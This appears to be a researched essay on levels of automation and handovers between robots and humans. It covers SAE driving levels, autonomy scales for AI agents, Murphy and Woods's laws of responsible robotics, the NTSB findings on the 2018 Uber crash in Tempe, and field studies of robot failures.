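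Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that a model of the trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of automation could address some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens had worked on a major test of that trade-off, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then measured how well the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

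More automation correlated with better routine performance (an average of 0.51 across 16 experiments) but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (an average of −0.34 across nine). Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when designs went from software that informs people to software that chooses or carries out the action, though that correlation, −0.90, is based on only two experiments.

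This is evidence that ranking automation can be useful, because designers who know that a higher degree of automation will make failures harder to recover from can plan for it. The task force's dismissal of levels doesn't allow for such a finding. The result also supports the task force's complaint about roadmaps, because it means that each step up makes recovery harder.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. In those four, routine performance improved with more automation for airline pilots, worsened for military personnel, and did not change in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Automation had no effect on the operators' routine performance and improved their awareness of the situation, whereas the meta-analysis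 had found that awareness tended to get worse.

Five experiments with such mixed results are a poor basis for predicting what will happen in a control room or at a disaster. They don't justify ruling out the trade-off either, particularly since only one of the five, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a failure. It found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning are also skeptical of the alternatives, warning that an approach built only around teamwork or trust could narrow designers' thinking just as levels have.

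### Levels since 2012

The Defense Science Board kept much of the task force's thinking. Its next major study of the subject, the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), had different chairs but also defined autonomy as the delegation of decisions within set boundaries. It cited Bradshaw and colleagues when explaining why it sometimes refers to "autonomous capabilities" instead of autonomous systems. However, it narrowed the definition to exclude machines that follow fixed rules without deviation, much as Murphy's textbook does.

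Levels of autonomy are widely used outside the Pentagon. The best-known scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and the US road safety regulator has adopted it. The scale has six levels for cars: no driving automation, driver assistance, and partial, conditional, high and full automation. Canellas and Haga point out that these names describe only what the car can do.

They are most critical of Level 2, at which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver does everything else, including watching for whatever the car misses. Engineers have automated what they can and left the other tasks to the driver, without checking whether those tasks make a sensible job for a person. All five fatal Tesla crashes that Canellas and Haga had counted by 2020 involved cars at this level.

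The SAE standard includes warnings against reading too much into a level. It "imposes no requirements," and manufacturers assign the level based on what they intended the feature to do, so nobody has to measure it. One car can also have features at different levels. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the scale leaves out automatic emergency braking, even though a car that brakes for itself is doing part of the driving.

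Still, the SAE levels are a quick way to tell whether somebody has to watch the road, which would take longer to explain with the task force's framework. The driver must watch at Level 2, but nobody in the car has to at Level 4, where Waymo's taxis operate. A regulator or a passenger may need to know little more than that, though an engineer designing the dashboard needs to know much more.

The newest scales are for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

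| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plans and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

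This scale answers some of the 2012 criticism. It describes the relationship between person and machine, and its creators say that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so developers could run the same software at any of the five levels. Like Bradshaw and colleagues, they needed a second dimension, so they also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly how much an agent is able to do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

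They return to a single number with their proposed "autonomy certificates," in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. Their suggested test also makes the level depend on capability again. Evaluators would first run the agent with no human help, then add help in stages until it succeeded often enough, and base its level on the help it needed. An agent designed to run alone but unable to finish its tasks without help would therefore get a lower level than its design implies.

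The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to help companies rate the risk of their own agents, with stricter controls at higher levels, and cites the SAE scale as proof that regulation can be based on levels. This purpose differs from that of the roadmaps the task force criticized, and a rough ranking may be good enough for deciding which agents to inspect first. The scale is less helpful to engineers who want to build an agent at a particular level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts the same two dimensions but finds no systematic account of how to adjust a system along either, much as Bradshaw and colleagues complained in 2013 that levels gave designers too little guidance.

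The confusion over competing definitions has returned as well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the scale by Feng and colleagues with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names each level after the AI's role instead of the user's. "Collaborator" is Level 2 on Feng's scale and Level 3 on Morris's. "Consultant" refers to the human on Feng's scale and the AI on Morris's. A buyer who is told that an agent is "Level 3" therefore needs to know which scale is being used.

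## Handovers between robot and human, and how they fail

A level of autonomy describes who is in control at a given moment. In their 2009 article "Beyond Asimov," Murphy and Woods were more concerned with transfers of control. A robot and a person may each perform well alone and still fail while one is taking over from the other.

### The three laws of responsible robotics

Murphy and Woods's alternatives to Asimov's laws are, in short:

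1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to others and obeys the first two laws.

The third law combines two requirements that can conflict. Woods told Ohio State University that nobody wants a robot to drive off a ledge, unless a person needs it to. The robot should stop at the edge by itself, but someone with the right authority should be able to take control and send it over the edge.

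The law starts from the premise that something will almost certainly disrupt a robot's work, though nobody can predict exactly what. Designers who concentrate on making the robot work alone tend to underestimate this, so they give little thought to how a person would take over. When the disruption comes, that person has been "out of the loop," meaning that the machine has been doing the work and the person has not been following it closely. They have to work out what is happening and what the robot has been doing, and then act, often with very little time.

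Murphy and Woods suggest several remedies, including guarded motion, in which a person drives the robot but its software blocks dangerous moves, such as hitting an obstacle, unless the driver explicitly orders them. Engineers have known how to do this since the 1960s. Murphy and Woods think it is uncommon mainly because it needs extra sensors, and customers who don't expect trouble see no reason to pay for them. Another remedy is to make robots respond safely when a connection fails. A drone that loses its radio signal should fly home, and a robot that loses its GPS position should stop.

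They also want designers to identify in advance which situations call for a handover and to write them into each person's role. For example, a drone pilot might take control before the aircraft flies between buildings instead of waiting for it to get into difficulty there.

However, the person should not always have final control. Some aircraft software keeps the plane within safe limits of speed and angle, and Murphy and Woods accept that a pilot may not be allowed to override it when there is too little time for a human to react. Under their third law, designers must decide who is better placed to act in each situation, which could mean giving the robot more authority.

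### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's sensors and cameras:

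| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other," and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still out of the car's path | Looking down |
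| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other," partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit the woman. The operator braked 0.7 seconds afterward.

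The first failure was in perception. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her past positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they sometimes encountered them.

The one-second delay was a deliberate part of the handover. Uber worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. If the hazard was still there after a second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not just to make it less severe. Uber relied on the operator to deal with the emergency, but the software did not alert her to it until the second was over.

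The operator could respond to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert just before the crash gave her only a fifth of a second to respond.

An alert at the start of the delay would probably still have come too late for the operator to stop the car. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time, but the software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid the crash, the operator had to notice the woman without the software's help. The investigators estimated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to do so if she had been watching the road.

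The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. The NTSB identified the probable cause of the crash as her failure to monitor the road and the software. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency," the tendency of people who rely on a machine to stop checking it properly. Research cited in the report found that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as they become rarer. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

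Murphy and Woods's argument explains why Uber should have expected its operators to stop paying attention, though it doesn't excuse watching television, which goes well beyond a lapse in attention. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video of them. Murphy's *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* cites experiments in which two responders sharing a robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone. Searching rubble is a different task from watching a road, so the figure does not apply directly to Uber's cars, but it suggests how much a second person can contribute.

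Volvo had also equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, which is similar to guarded motion. It worked when a person was driving but switched off when Uber's software took over. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of 20 variations, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

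The Tempe crash was therefore a failure of perception and supervision as well as of handover. It is good evidence for Murphy and Woods's claim that developers neglect handovers, since Uber's software left an emergency to the operator without alerting her. It is weaker evidence that a smoother handover would have solved the problem, because automatic braking might have saved the pedestrian's life without one.

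### How often do handovers fail?

The 2009 article describes "bumpy" transfers of control as a basic difficulty that "can contribute to failures," and cites decades of research on pilots and other operators instead of counting robot failures. It does not quite say that handovers often fail, and one crash is not enough to show that they do.

Murphy has counted robot failures in other work. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on 10 studies of 15 models of ground robot, including the robots at the World Trade Center and a group of 13 robots in regular use over two years. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), a thesis that Murphy supervised, examined 44 failures from 13 studies. The robots ran for an average of only 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common physical causes were the control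 system and the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings.

Carlson and Murphy divided failures into physical and human, and human failures into mistakes and slips. An operator who chooses the wrong way to fly a mission has made a mistake, while one who chooses the right way but performs a step out of order has made a slip. Slips were more common in Carlson's sample. Neither category isolates handovers. Taking over too late could be either, or the investigators might have recorded only the mechanical fault that came first.

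Murphy's best-known figure has the same limitation, because it doesn't show what share of failures involved handovers. In Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies*, she says that 51% of robot failures during disaster deployments were due to human error. In the interview *How Robots Are Changing Disaster Response and Recovery*, she describes reviewing 34 disasters for her book *Disaster Robotics* and finding 13 failures that ended a mission. The 51% must come from a larger set of failures, because six out of 13 would be 46% and seven would be 54%. She also traces the human error back to the designer, so the figure doesn't measure how often operators are to blame.

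In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2024), Murphy, Manzini and Peres examined the logs of 34 drone missions flown in Florida after Hurricane Ian in 2022. They found 51 human errors, and only three missions had none. Most of the errors did not involve controlling the drone. For example, squads returned from 27 missions with wrongly named data, which the data managers, including Murphy, had to sort out before the incident commanders could use it.

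Four missions produced no usable results. In three of them, a software bug pointed the camera in the wrong direction after takeoff. The drone flew the correct route by itself and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless for mapping. The pilots could have seen on their screens that the camera was not pointing straight down, but they did not notice, and each failure delayed the searchers by a day. The researchers suspect that the pilots trusted the whole system because its navigation was working.

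These three cases resemble Tempe, because the person supervising the machine didn't notice that it needed help. They are three of the 51 errors but account for three of the four lost missions. If the purpose of a handover is to bring in a person when the machine is failing, a handover that never starts should count as a failed one, though someone counting failed handovers could leave these cases out because control never changed hands.

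The Hurricane Ian sample is small, and the logs recorded what the squads delivered, not what happened in the air. Takeovers that went well would not appear in them, nor would late takeovers that still produced good data. Murphy describes two squads that accidentally sent their drones to map overlapping areas at the same altitude after Hurricane Michael in 2018. One squad saw the other drone in time, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. A failure rate would have to include successes like this one, and none of Murphy's studies counts them.

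The evidence suggests that when a supervisor misses the need to take over, the result can be much worse than an ordinary error, but it does not establish that handovers fail often.

Disasters probably make such misses more likely. Murphy argues that people make more errors when the combined demands of the task, of seeing through a robot's cameras and of working with others exceed what they can handle. Fatigue and stress lower that limit. At the 2018 Kilauea eruption, her team worked for more than 24 hours at a stretch, sometimes in respirators. One pilot's drone hovered instead of starting its automatic survey because nobody had reset an altitude limit left over from an earlier flight. The pilot eventually found the cause, but might not have found it in time if the fault had needed a response within seconds.

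### Sharing the work or removing the person

Murphy and Woods want smoother handovers, but others have drawn different conclusions from the same problem. One is to keep the person involved throughout, so there is less to hand over. Bradshaw and colleagues write that when people and machines work closely together on a shared task, the idea of handing it over "becomes incongruous." Their example is a team of human analysts and software agents investigating a cyberattack as it unfolds. The software might sort through network traffic while an analyst tests a theory about what the intruder wants, and each would keep changing what the other does next. Bradshaw and colleagues still want machines to manage handovers well in other kinds of work.

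Johnson, Bradshaw and their coworkers have turned this into a design method. It requires a robot to be observable, so that people can see what it is doing; predictable, so that they can tell what it will do next; and directable, so that they can change what it does. The Uber car was directable, since the operator could take control by touching the wheel or the brake. But it was not observable at the critical moment, because the software did not show her that it had detected something in the road and could not consistently classify it.

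Johnson and Bradshaw's institute, IHMC, took part in all three phases of the DARPA Robotics Challenge (IHMC, 2017). In the 2015 finals, robots had to complete eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, turning a valve and climbing stairs, while DARPA deliberately disrupted communications with their operators. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight, according to The Robot Report. MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* describes other robots grasping at air and walking into walls. IHMC came second, with a system that let the operator take control whenever the robot seemed unable to proceed.

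That is still a handover, but an operator who has been following the robot's plan can take over one step, such as placing the robot's hand on a valve, and then let the robot continue. Someone who has not been following the plan has to understand the whole situation first.

IHMC's result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the teams also differed in their robots, budgets and skill. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017) provides somewhat better evidence. It reports observations of 20 teams' operators at work and finds that balancing the operator's work with the robot's helped teams perform the tasks.

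Being involved throughout can also mean approving one small step after another. Murphy (2015), in *Meta‐analysis of Autonomy at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*, surveyed teams from the earlier trials and found that they generally used supervision and simulation this way, rather than to rehearse the entire sequence of actions. A rehearsal might have shown an operator in advance that the robot would struggle to reach the valve. An operator approving each movement separately might not notice the problem until the robot was already in the wrong place.

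Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that her team had begun by assuming that all its robots would be autonomous, but that one of its biggest findings was that operations "have to be co-operative."

Many developers of driverless cars have reached the opposite conclusion and would rather remove the human driver and build a car that can stop safely by itself. They reason that if people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and get worse as it improves, then a person in the driver's seat is an unreliable safeguard. The NTSB's findings give this argument some support, since its investigators wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. When Uber resumed testing, it instead put a second operator back in the car and monitored in real time whether the operators were paying attention. That made sense for software still in development, which was likely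 to need help more often than a finished product.

Driverless taxis still involve handovers, because the cars send requests for advice to remote staff. A staff member who has not been following the trip has to understand the street through the car's cameras, possibly with a delay. Murphy and Woods warned in 2009 that remote operators start at a disadvantage for these reasons.

The new handover is safer in one important way because the car can often stop and wait. If a taxi stops at a confusing construction site, a slow answer from the remote worker delays the passenger by a few minutes. The operator in Tempe, by contrast, had to act while the car was moving at about 40 mph.

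But the remote worker can help only if the car sends a request. Uber's software tracked a pedestrian for more than four seconds before it detected an emergency, and if a car with nobody inside made the same error, nothing would trigger a request for help during that time. Waymo's safety record suggests that its cars seldom make errors this serious. When one does, there is no driver who might notice first, so the car's emergency braking has to work.
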